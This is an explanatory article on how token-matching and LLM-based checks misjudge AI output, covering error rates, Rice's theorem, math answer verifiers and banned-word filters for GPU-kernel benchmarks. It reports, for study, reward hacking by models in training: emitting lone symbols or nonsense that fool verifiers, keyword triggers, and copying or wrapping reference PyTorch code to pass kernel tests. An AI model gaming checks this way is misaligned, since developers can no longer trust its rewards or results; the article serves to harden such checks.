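# Why token-matching checks misjudge the meaning of AI output, and how bypass hunting hardens them

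## What a token match can and cannot decide

An automatic check accepts or rejects AI output without a person reading it. Some checks compare a model's answer with an answer key. Others search generated code for banned function names, run the code against tests, or give it to a second language model to grade. Developers use checks to score benchmarks, filter what reaches users, and train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces many attempts at a task, a check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely.

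Many checks on AI output are token-matching checks, which decide from the presence, absence or exact form of strings in the text. Developers usually use them to test for a semantic property, which is a property of what a text or program means or does. Rewording that preserves the meaning doesn't change a semantic property. For example, whether a function sorts is a semantic property, but a token-matching check can only look for strings such as "sort" in its source. Output that passes a check without having the property the check is meant to detect is a bypass, and a model that earns its reward through bypasses instead of doing the task is reward hacking. Developers can also look for bypasses on purpose, attacking a check in rounds and repairing it after each one.

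### Four functions and one word

Suppose a company requires its code to write customer records to disk only in encrypted form, and enforces the rule by searching each generated function for the string "encrypt". Here are four functions it might check.

```python
def save_a(record):
    disk.write(encrypt(record, KEY))

def save_b(record):
    disk.write(aes_seal(record, KEY))

def save_c(record):
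    # encrypt the record before writing
    disk.write(record)

def save_d(record):
    if False:
        record = encrypt(record, KEY)
    disk.write(record)
```

The first two protect the record, though `save_b` does so through a library function with a different name. The other two write it unencrypted. `save_c` has the word only in a comment, and `save_d` has a real call on a line that never runs.

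| | Function encrypts | Function does not encrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | `save_a` | `save_c`, `save_d` (false accepts) |
| Check rejects | `save_b` (false reject) | none |

The false accept rate is the share of defective outputs that the check accepts, here two out of two. The false reject rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here one out of two. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checks in reinforcement learning, defines both rates the same way but calls a false accept a "false positive" and a false reject a "false negative". Writers on security scanners use those names the other way round, because a "positive" there is a warning. In *Static Analysis for Security*, an article hosted by the software-security vendor Black Duck, a false positive is a warning about code that has no bug.

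If we add a fifth function that writes the record in plaintext and never mentions encryption, the check rejects it, and the false accept rate drops from 100% to 67% even though the check hasn't changed. An error rate always depends on both the check and the set of outputs it is measured on.

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a study of language models on money-laundering cases, used a keyword check that required each written chain of reasoning to name at least two categories of feature, two laundering patterns and two categories of structural marker. The check passed 397 of 470 records with a correct verdict (84.5%) and 298 of 530 with an incorrect one (56.2%). So 43% of the records that passed had the wrong verdict, compared with 53% before filtering. Even that modest gain may overstate how well the check works, since 148 of the 1,000 chains were empty and failed automatically. The study also judged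 the check by whether the verdict was correct, which is only a proxy for sound reasoning. A chain can name all the right markers even if the transaction data doesn't support them.

### Wording and meaning do not correspond one to one

The same meaning can be worded in many ways, so a check that accepts only some of those wordings rejects correct output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a forecasting question whose answer key reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" while the model replies "the FBI" or "F.B.I.". Exact comparison marks such replies wrong, while looser rules accept some answers that are wrong.

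String comparison can reject a large share of correct answers. In *Less Is More* (2026), language models wrote database-style queries about the structure of a program. For one 72-billion-parameter model, 26.7% of the queries matched the reference query as text, while 43.3% returned the reference result when executed. If every textual match also returned the right result, string comparison rejected 38% of the correct queries. The gap between the two rates shrank when the model instead filled in a structured form, which a fixed program translated into a query the same way every time. Restricting the form of the output brings wording closer to meaning, and it often takes less work than writing a more sophisticated pattern.

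False rejects are also more common for some models than for others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared scoring by regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) with human scoring. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Gemma-3-27B scored higher than Qwen-3-32B with regular expressions but lower with human scoring. The models differ in formatting habits, such as putting an answer in bold or in a box, and the patterns partly measured those habits.

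The same wording can also appear in texts with opposite meanings. "We no longer encrypt backups" contains the required word, which can also appear in a comment, a quotation, an error message or a line of dead code. Widening the pattern to include "seal" and "cipher" would let `save_b` pass, but it would also pass any function that merely mentions a sealed envelope. This is why lowering one error rate often raises the other. These problems also affect contracts, policies and requirements documents, but what follows applies only to programs.

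### Rice's theorem

Checks on programs face a further obstacle that better patterns cannot remove. Suppose all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let φₘ be the function that program m computes. This function may be partial, meaning that the program runs forever on some inputs. Let P be any set of such functions. By Rice's theorem, if P contains some but not all computable functions, no algorithm can take any program number m and always halt with a correct answer to whether φₘ is in P.

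Lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin give this form and note that it relies on the condition that any two programs computing the same function are either both in Q or both outside it. A property of programs is semantic if it meets this condition. "Contains the string encrypt" does not, because renaming a function can change the answer without changing the program's behaviour, and a text search decides it easily. Black Duck's claim that the theorem covers any non-trivial question about a program is therefore too broad.

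The proof turns a supposed decider for the property into a decider for the halting problem, the question whether a given program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer in general. Suppose an algorithm D decides some non-trivial property, say "computes an encrypted version of its input". A program that loops forever on every input lacks this property. (If it had the property, one would argue about the opposite property instead.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program b has it. Now take any program a and any input i, and write a new program t:

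1. On input x, run a on i and throw the result away.
2. Then run b on x and return what b returns.

If a halts on i, t computes the same function as b and so has the property. If a does not halt on i, t never reaches step 2, computes nothing, and lacks the property. We can therefore use D's output on t to decide whether a halts on i. D reads t without running it, so this procedure always finishes. That contradicts Turing's result, so D cannot exist.

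Any parser can detect simple dead code, such as the body of `if False`. But if the program runs `a` on input `i` just before the encrypting line, that line runs exactly when `a` halts on `i`. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland list whether a line can be reached among the questions that can be converted into the halting problem in this way.

Rice's theorem leaves room for checks that work on particular programs. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) stated the result for sets of numbers that a program can list, and immediately added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the same point against an argument that advanced AI must be uncontrollable because its behaviour is undecidable.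 Engineers want to know about particular programs, and they have proved operating systems correct. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. A check for `save_a` to `save_d` may therefore be right about every function it is ever run on, particularly if one generator writes them all in a narrow style.

Rice showed that even for programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of the whole set of values a program produces. But running such a program on one chosen input shows what it returns, and testing relies on this difference.

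A check can also avoid Rice's theorem by allowing one kind of error. If it accepts only programs it has proved correct, it never accepts a defective one, but it rejects correct programs whose proofs it fails to find. Black Duck calls a scanner sound when, under stated assumptions, it misses no bugs, and repeats a joke from the field that too many false alarms lead to 100% missed bugs because people stop using the tool. Rice's theorem guarantees some error on arbitrary programs, but the designer of the check can influence which kind.

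### Stronger kinds of check

Between a text search and a proof lie several kinds of check that use more information about the program.

| Check | What it takes into account | Result on the four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Characters or words in the text | Accepts `save_a`, `save_c`, `save_d` |
| Syntax tree | Grammatical structure: which text is a call and which a comment | Accepts `save_a`, `save_d` |
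| Reachability and data flow | Which lines can run, and where their values go | Accepts `save_a`, and `save_b` if its list of ciphers includes `aes_seal` |
| Tests | Behaviour on the inputs tried | Accept `save_a`, `save_b` |
| Proof | Behaviour on all inputs, relative to a written specification | Accepts `save_a`, `save_b` once someone supplies the proofs |
| LLM judge | The whole text, including names and stated intentions | Probably accepts `save_a`, `save_b`, without a guarantee |

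The early steps have long been used in software security. According to Black Duck, the Unix search tool grep treats a file as a stream of characters, so a search for the dangerous C function `gets` also finds a comment warning against it and a variable called `begetsNextChild`. Scanners such as ITS4, released in 2000, first split the source into the units of the programming language, which removes both mistakes but still leaves many false alarms. Later tools parse the code. Semgrep, according to its maker's article *Stop grepping code*, uses the same parser to turn the search query and the source into trees, then looks for the query's tree inside the source's. Data-flow analysis also follows values through a function, a module or a whole program, which takes more computation as the scope grows.

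Tests check what code does, not how it is written. A test that stores a record, confirms that the bytes on disk differ from it and decrypts them again treats `save_a` and `save_b` alike. It would also catch a redefined `encrypt` that returns its input unchanged, which a pattern or tree match would accept. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many samples from a model, warns that unit tests treat code as a black box, cover less than a proof checker does, and can both accept incorrect code and reject correct code. A proof covers every input but establishes only what the specification states, and a specification may be vacuous, meaning that code can satisfy it without the part that matters ever applying.

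The LLM judge comes last in the table because it works on a different principle, not because it is the most reliable. It can recognise that `aes_seal` encrypts even if nobody has listed the name, and it works on prose as well as code. *EuroLLM-22B* found correlations above 96% between such judges and human scorers. Judging code is harder. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) sorted the judges' mistakes by cause. In 37% of the false accepts, the judge missed wrong behaviour, such as the lack of a null check that the task explicitly required. In 33% of the false rejects, it cited statements that were not in the code or reported features as missing when they were present. A few apparent false rejects were correct, because the tests used as the reference had passed broken code. Judges can also react to surface tokens. Gupta and Joshi cite work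 in which LLM judges approved a response consisting of a single colon.

What a check compares and who built it predict the direction of its errors better than its place in the table does. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rules that match answers mostly reject correct work, and generative judges mostly accept wrong work. But rules that test a substitute for the intended property also accept wrong work, and tests written by a model mostly reject correct work.

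### Many attempts at one check

A false accept rate of 2% is small for a single output, but the chance of at least one false accept grows with the number of defective outputs submitted. Suppose a system submits k defective outputs, each with an independent probability a of passing. The check rejects all of them with probability (1−a)^k, so at least one passes with probability 1−(1−a)^k. For a = 2% and k = 50, this is about 64%.

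Usually some of the tries are correct. Let p be the share of correct tries and r the false reject rate. Of everything the check accepts, the correct share is then

(1−r)p / [(1−r)p + a(1−p)].

Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when a system picks at random among its accepted tries at a task, its chance of a correct answer rises with the number of tries towards the share of accepted tries that are correct, but never exceeds it. If a check accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones (a = 2%, r = 0), 85% of the accepted output is correct when the model solves the task one time in ten, but only 34% is when it solves the task one time in a hundred.

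Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect on programming problems. They used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests to choose among hundreds of samples per problem, then ran the chosen solutions against a much larger hidden test suite. Solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so much so that some weak models with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a strong one. When wrong solutions carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computation was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

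The independence assumption may not hold. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 96%. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. False accepts can cluster in the same way. If a check accepts every wrong answer on 2% of tasks and none on the rest, the chance of a false accept is still 2% after fifty tries. The 64% calculated under independence is therefore the upper end for a producer that does not change. Repeating the check helps little where errors cluster. In one of Iyengar's data sets, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

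A producer that learns from the verdicts can do far worse than the formula. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a check that was perfect except that it passed any answer containing a chosen keyword. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, the model trained with a faultless check solved 85.6% of problems. Training levelled off at 64.3% when the keyword was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python". In the "python" case, the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to otherwise sound working. The initial false accept rate did not predict the damage. In a related experiment the check accepted near misses, and limiting these to one side of the true answer lowered the initial rate but made the outcome worse.

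*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a more reassuring result for random errors: training moves in the right direction as long as the check accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The analysis assumes that a model cannot learn to trigger the errors, whereas a token match's verdict is a fixed function of the text, so text that wrongly passes once will pass again. However, Egashira and colleagues found that trigger phrases that were rare at the start and appeared with wrong answers tended to disappear during training before the model could exploit them.

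### Where the property is textual

A token match is the right tool when the requirement is about the text itself. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends deterministic assertions for valid JSON (a common data format), required keywords and prohibited terms. Token matches also suit instruction-following tests that ask for a given layout, and *EuroLLM-22B* would score format only in such tests. A parser or a string search can check these requirements, so an LLM judge would add cost and error.

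One way to tell whether a token match can enforce a rule is to reword the output without changing its meaning and see whether the right verdict changes. A string search exactly enforces a rule that a particular access key must not appear in a log file, but it can't reliably enforce a rule that the log must not reveal the key, because a model could print the key backwards and the search would miss it.

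## Matching the final answer to a mathematics problem

Many mathematics problems have a short final answer that can be compared with a single number or expression in the answer key. The semantic property to check is whether the two have the same value. For fractions, decimals and many algebraic expressions, a program can decide this exactly. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the check isn't judging what a program does. Answer checks still make large errors, both by accepting wrong answers and by rejecting correct ones.

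### How a rule-based answer check works

A rule-based answer check is a hand-written program that extracts the final answer from the model's output, normalises it and compares it with the answer key. Cai, Wang and colleagues describe a typical one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). They prompt the model to put its result inside `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The program parses the contents of the last box as a number or fraction and returns a reward of 1 if it equals the key and 0 otherwise. Because the program doesn't check the reasoning, a right answer reached through wrong steps also earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi count that as a false accept if the developer wanted valid reasoning.

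Suppose the key is 448/15625 and the model answers 0.028672. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 64 gives 28,672/1,000,000. A check that compares text rejects the answer, even if it first strips out spaces and LaTeX commands. A check that parses both sides into exact fractions accepts it. In Python:

```python
from fractions import Fraction

"448/15625" == "0.028672"                       # False
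Fraction("448/15625") == Fraction("0.028672")   # True
```

Some checks convert both sides to decimals and accept any answer within a tolerance. This also lets 0.028672 through, but a tolerance of 0.1% would let through the rounded value 0.0287 too. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a check accepting answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger, which is consistent with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand.

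Extraction can fail before any comparison, for example if the model gives the right answer outside the box. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which the extraction method alone changed scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

### Correct answers that rules reject

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected false rejects on a large scale and sorted them into seven classes. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each class.

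| Class of difference | Answer key | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 6 1/64 | 6.015625 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

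Differences in language were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. Better parsing fixes some of these. Algebra software can confirm that 2^(−2/3) equals 1/∛4, and a rule can sort a list before comparing it if the order doesn't matter.

Other cases depend on the question, so comparing the two answers is not enough. The taxonomy includes a key of 600/7 with an answer of 85.71. These are not equal, and whether the answer is good enough depends on whether the question required an exact value. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a key of π/4 and an answer of 45°, which match because the required answer is an angle.

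To count false rejects, Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based check, rejected 226,000 answers that were properly boxed. Two other language models reviewed the rejections and agreed that 87,000 of the answers (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that 199 were correct. They did not look for correct answers that the two models had missed, so the count may be low.

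The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, although the paper's abstract applies it to all of the model's answers. The false reject rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, was probably nearer 10%, because most of the roughly one million answers were accepted.

Huang and colleagues measured the false reject rate more directly. They ran three popular rule-based checks on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. On a sample of 1,000 answers, those verdicts closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They report recall, the share of correct answers that a check accepts, so the false reject rate is one minus that figure.

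| False reject rate | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| HuggingFace | 5% | 12% | 53% |

Skywork-OR1 contains harder mathematics problems, and WebInstruct-Verified covers fields such as physics and finance. The recalls behind the last column are 0.35, 0.58 and 0.47. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.98 for all three, so almost all the errors were rejections of correct answers. The VERL check probably rejects the most because it mostly compares strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX. But even the better parsers missed about half of the correct answers when the answers were less uniform.

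Rule-based checks also reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. The HuggingFace check rejected 8% of correct answers from models that write long chains of reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving complex problems whose answers are harder to match.

These results date from 2025 and come from open models that are small by current standards. The 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi describes a recent audit that needed no judge because it rewrote each answer key into a form certified to be mathematically identical. Four configurations of widely used checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of them, so two teams using that library could report very different scores for the same answers. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs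 it was supposed to handle.

### Replacing the rules with a language model

A language model can recognise that "odd" answers the question and convert degrees to radians, so developers often use one in place of the rules. But it can wrongly reject and wrongly accept more answers than the rules do. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based check wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while an LLM verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

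Gupta and Joshi report that the LLM verifier wrongly rejected 16.2% of answers and wrongly accepted 33.6%. These are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate the error rates. The verifier rejected 81 correct answers, which means at most 419 answers were wrong. It accepted 168 of those, so its false accept rate was at least 40%. In total, it misjudged 249 of the 500 answers, about as many as random guessing would.

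Other language models do far better at this task. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, without any special training, only the key and the final answer. It had a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.954 on MATH, about the same as the best rules. Cai and colleagues describe an LLM verifier that receives the problem and the whole solution, which is harder to judge and may account for part of the difference.

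A hybrid check keeps the rules and sends only the answers they reject to a language model. The model can accept correct answers that the rules rejected, but it can't reverse an acceptance, so the hybrid can't have more false rejects or fewer false accepts than the rules alone. In tests by Huang and colleagues, hybrids raised recall by about three points, and precision averaged around 98%.

The hybrid also helped in training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. Accuracy was 55.0% after training with the HuggingFace rules alone, and 57.3% when an unmodified DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rechecked the answers those rules rejected.

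### Training against a more accurate verifier

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the hybrid by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter reviewer on about 20,000 examples of the comparison task. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. Despite these gains, a model trained against it peaked at only 55.6% and then collapsed.

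Around iteration 450 of that run, the reward rose suddenly. To check whether the model had improved, the researchers had GPT-4o score its answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's scores did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply towards the end of training. GPT-4o is an LLM judge and could have been mistaken, but accuracy on the benchmarks fell too. The outputs also left little doubt that the model had not improved, because most of the bypasses were a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text, with no answer.

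The same thing happened on Skywork-OR1 and WebInstruct-Verified. On WebInstruct-Verified, the HuggingFace rules reject 53% of correct answers, yet training with them raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 36.4% to 41.4%. Training with the hybrid check, which includes the fine-tuned reviewer, lowered accuracy slightly to 35.9%. The hybrid recognised more correct answers than the rules did, but it also accepted nonsense. A different fine-tuned reviewer, general-verifier, brought accuracy to 45.0%, so using a language model in the check doesn't always do harm.

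Cai and colleagues trained four models and got lower average scores for all of them when the only source of reward was an LLM judge than when it was rules. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 12.6% before training, 15.9% after training with the rules, and 8.7% after training with the judge.

A developer might have spotted the weak verifier beforehand with a test like the one Huang and colleagues ran. They tried 13 kinds of empty or misleading output on 16 verifiers and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a verifier accepted. The highest rate was 77.9%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one kind of output. Larger models mostly resisted better, but specialisation in mathematics seemed to hurt: Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average and Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%. The small xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted almost none of the attempts.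 When the researchers used one of them in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. They suggest that verifiers that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because misleading text can steer that reasoning.

These rates did not fully predict which training runs would fail. The off-the-shelf reviewer accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of attempts and the fine-tuned one in 29.5%, but only training with the fine-tuned reviewer led to reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the off-the-shelf reviewer's faults. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with another LLM judge in which five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs. A training run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

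### What each kind of error does to training

Random errors are the mildest case. *Rate or Fate?* showed that they slow training but don't turn it in the wrong direction as long as correct answers pass more often than wrong ones. With a false accept rate of a and a false reject rate of r, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1−r and a wrong one earns a, so the difference that training can learn from is 1−r−a. For the VERL check on WebInstruct-Verified, r = 0.65 and a is close to 0, so the difference is about 0.35, compared with 1 for a check that makes no errors.

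Experiments that deliberately flip rewards mostly agree with the formula. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the formula does not predict. False accepts also did more harm than false rejects in a study of code generation that held 1−r−a at 0.3. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts, 16.0 when most were false rejects, and 20.8 with a clean reward.

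The false rejects of a rule-based check are systematic, and their main harm is lost training signal. All of the experiments by Xu, Huang and Cai use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group gets the same verdict, the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts and writes the answer in a form that the check doesn't recognise. All eight attempts then count as failures, and the model learns nothing from the correct one. Early in the runs by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% according to language-model labels.

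It is less clear how much a model gains when developers repair these errors. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to review rejected answers, and the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all the gain came from their own benchmark of 250 hard-to-verify answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On three standard benchmarks, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +1.0 points. But Prime Verifier scored those three, so a model that had learned to give correct answers in forms the verifier doesn't recognise would have received no credit for them.

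Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV and got lower averages than with rules alone for three of their four models. When they also used these rechecks to estimate the false reject rate, and gave rejections less weight and acceptances more weight as the estimate rose, all four models got their best averages.

False accepts can cause anything from almost no harm to complete collapse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied false accepts that arise naturally in tests of short programs. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks under two rewards, one based on the original tests (about three per task) and the other on a separate set (about 105 per task). Each version ran five times, for 400 steps each time.

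The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On held-out tasks scored by the larger test set, the model trained with the stronger tests did only 0.20 points better than the one trained with the weak tests. The upper 95% bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. An exploratory review of all 2,821 rewarded cases found that 47.6% were genuinely wrong programs, so not all the false accepts were quirks of the larger test set. The rate of false accepts stayed flat during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang takes this to mean that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to exploit the tests, though this evidence is also exploratory.

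One model collapsed while the other barely got worse because a lone symbol could earn a reward on any problem, whereas a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually no use on the next. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the studies they survey that a false accept becomes dangerous when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The same happened with the keyword checks in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

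The comparison is limited because one experiment concerned code and the other mathematics, and because Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters while Huang's had 7 billion. Training length is less likely to explain the difference in results. Huang's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's scores after 200 to 450 steps, while false accepts did not increase when Zhang's experiment was continued to twice its original length.

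Zhang could also predict before training which tasks would produce the most false accepts. Zhang ran 16 sampled solutions per task through both sets of tests to give each task a leakiness score. This score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false accepts that training later rewarded. A developer can do the same for any check that has a stricter, slower counterpart. The score shows which tasks are prone to false accepts, but not how much a model will lose by training on them.

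## Banning words to stop copied GPU kernels

A program that copies its reference solution gets every output right, so comparing outputs can't reveal the copying. Developers who train models to write fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) ran into this problem, and some responded by banning words.

### The KernelBench task

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, which does thousands of small calculations at once. PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, comes with ready-made kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices. In *KernelBench*, a benchmark that Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, a language model gets a reference program written in PyTorch and has to write a faster version that produces the same output. The 250 main problems are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete model architectures. A test harness runs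 both programs on random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance and measures how long each program takes. The speedup is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest solution for GELU, a function that neural networks apply to every number in a large array. PyTorch computed it with seven kernels, each reading the array from memory and writing it back. GPT-5.5 wrote one kernel that read each number once, did all seven steps and stored the result, and it ran 8.5 times as fast.

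The benchmark's developers want the new kernel to do the work. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this property, because it depends on more than the function a program computes. A genuine kernel and a copy of the reference compute the same function, so adding test inputs doesn't help, though only the genuine kernel is acceptable. *CodeChecker*, the documentation of a check for another kernel-writing system, gives this as a reason to inspect the code, since that system's runtime tests don't detect whether a program defines and launches a kernel.

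Timing gives some protection against copying. A copy runs at PyTorch's speed (a speedup of 1), so a benchmark that counts only programs faster than PyTorch gives it no credit. But copying is worthwhile if a training reward also gives credit for correct output.

### Kevin's banned words

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench problems to train a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. A program with the wrong output scored 0, and a correct one scored

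S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's running time) / (the program's running time).

A copy of the reference would score 1.3 under this formula, while a genuine kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch would score 0.8. Most genuine attempts scored much lower. Before training, the base model QwQ-32B wrote a correct kernel in 11% of its eight-try runs. Its best kernels averaged a speedup of 0.08, counting failures as zero, so its average score was about 0.11, less than a tenth of a copy's score.

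The training method, GRPO, makes this worse. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 is a copy and the other 15 are honest failures. The copy then gets +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, however small the copy's reward was. If eight answers succeeded equally well, each would get only +1. Consistent with this, Baronio and colleagues found that reward hacking tends to appear when tasks are too hard for the model. They saw it often in early runs with a 7-billion-parameter model and switched to the stronger QwQ-32B to reduce it.

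They also banned words. The paper lists three exploits and the response to each, but not when each rule was introduced. For each ban, the last column of the table gives an invented example of an honest program it would reject.

| Exploit | Words that earn a score of 0 | Honest program that the ban would reject |
|---|---|---|
| The program calls the PyTorch operation that it should replace | "torch.nn", "torch.nn.functional" | A custom GELU kernel with the comment "replaces torch.nn.functional.gelu" |
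| The program falls back on PyTorch inside error handling when its own kernel fails | "try", "except" | A custom kernel with the comment "one thread per matrix entry", because "entry" contains "try" |
| The program replaces its own attempt with an empty class that inherits everything from the reference | "pass" | A custom kernel with the comment "second pass: divide by the sum" |

A check that matched whole words would accept the kernel with "entry" in its comment, but it would still reject a legitimate program that uses `try` to read a saved setting and runs its own kernel whether or not the file exists.

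Baronio and colleagues do not report a false reject rate for the bans. Taken literally, the first ban would reject their own examples, so the actual check must have allowed some exceptions. Their prompt permits `torch.nn` for storing and initialising a model's parameters, its sample solution imports `torch.nn`, and a kernel the paper presents as a success uses `torch.nn.Module` and `torch.nn.Parameter`. The reference program for that kernel also contains the comment "Forward pass of the model", so a model that kept the comment could have broken the third rule.

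Such false rejects may do little harm during training, because a model can learn to leave a word out of its comments. Banning a word that legitimate programs need would do more harm. But a model can also learn to avoid the word while keeping the exploit. KernelBench's reference program for the ReLU operation calls `torch.relu`, which does the same job as a function in `torch.nn` but doesn't contain the banned string.

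On problems with several operations, QwQ-32B also copied in part, writing custom kernels for the easy steps but leaving the most compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues then gave a score of 0 to any program that used PyTorch's functional operators.

### From patterns to syntax trees

*Kernel Static Checker* (simonguozirui, 2025) added similar rules to KernelBench itself in December 2025. It uses regular expressions to look for the same three exploits: wrapped PyTorch operations, fallbacks in error handling and inheritance from the reference. Depending on the settings, it also bans some high-level PyTorch operations. It requires the code to contain features of CUDA or another GPU language. It returns errors and warnings separately, so a developer can review a merely suspicious program without rejecting it.

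The checker's author warns that its list is incomplete and that it does not replace runtime checks, and suggests adding syntax-tree checks. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one that parses each program with Python's parser and rejects it if it contains no CUDA kernel or leaves all the reference operations to existing frameworks. A syntax-tree version of Kevin's bans would accept the kernels with "entry" and "second pass" in their comments, but would still reject the legitimate program that reads a setting inside `try`.

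KernelBench solutions usually store CUDA code as a string inside a Python program, and Python's parser doesn't analyse the contents of strings. Unless a tool also parses the CUDA code, it can only look for a kernel there by searching the text.

Developers also disagree about how much of the work the new kernel must do. Kevin's stricter rule gave no reward if any functional operator stayed in PyTorch, whereas *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* objects only to programs that delegate all of them. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists calling NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS instead of writing CUDA code as a common hack. But Zhang and colleagues count a GPT-5.5 program as a real improvement even though it left the matrix multiplication to cuBLAS. The program merged the four steps after the multiplication into one kernel and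 ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch with 16-bit numbers. Accepting this program would be a false accept under the stricter definition, while rejecting it would be a false reject under the looser one, so a developer has to choose a definition before measuring a check's error rates.

### Six ways to avoid using a kernel

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a GPU language embedded in Python. They identified six types of hack, only one of which leaves out the custom kernel altogether.

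| Type | What happens to the custom kernel | Does the program refer to a kernel it defines? |
|---|---|---|
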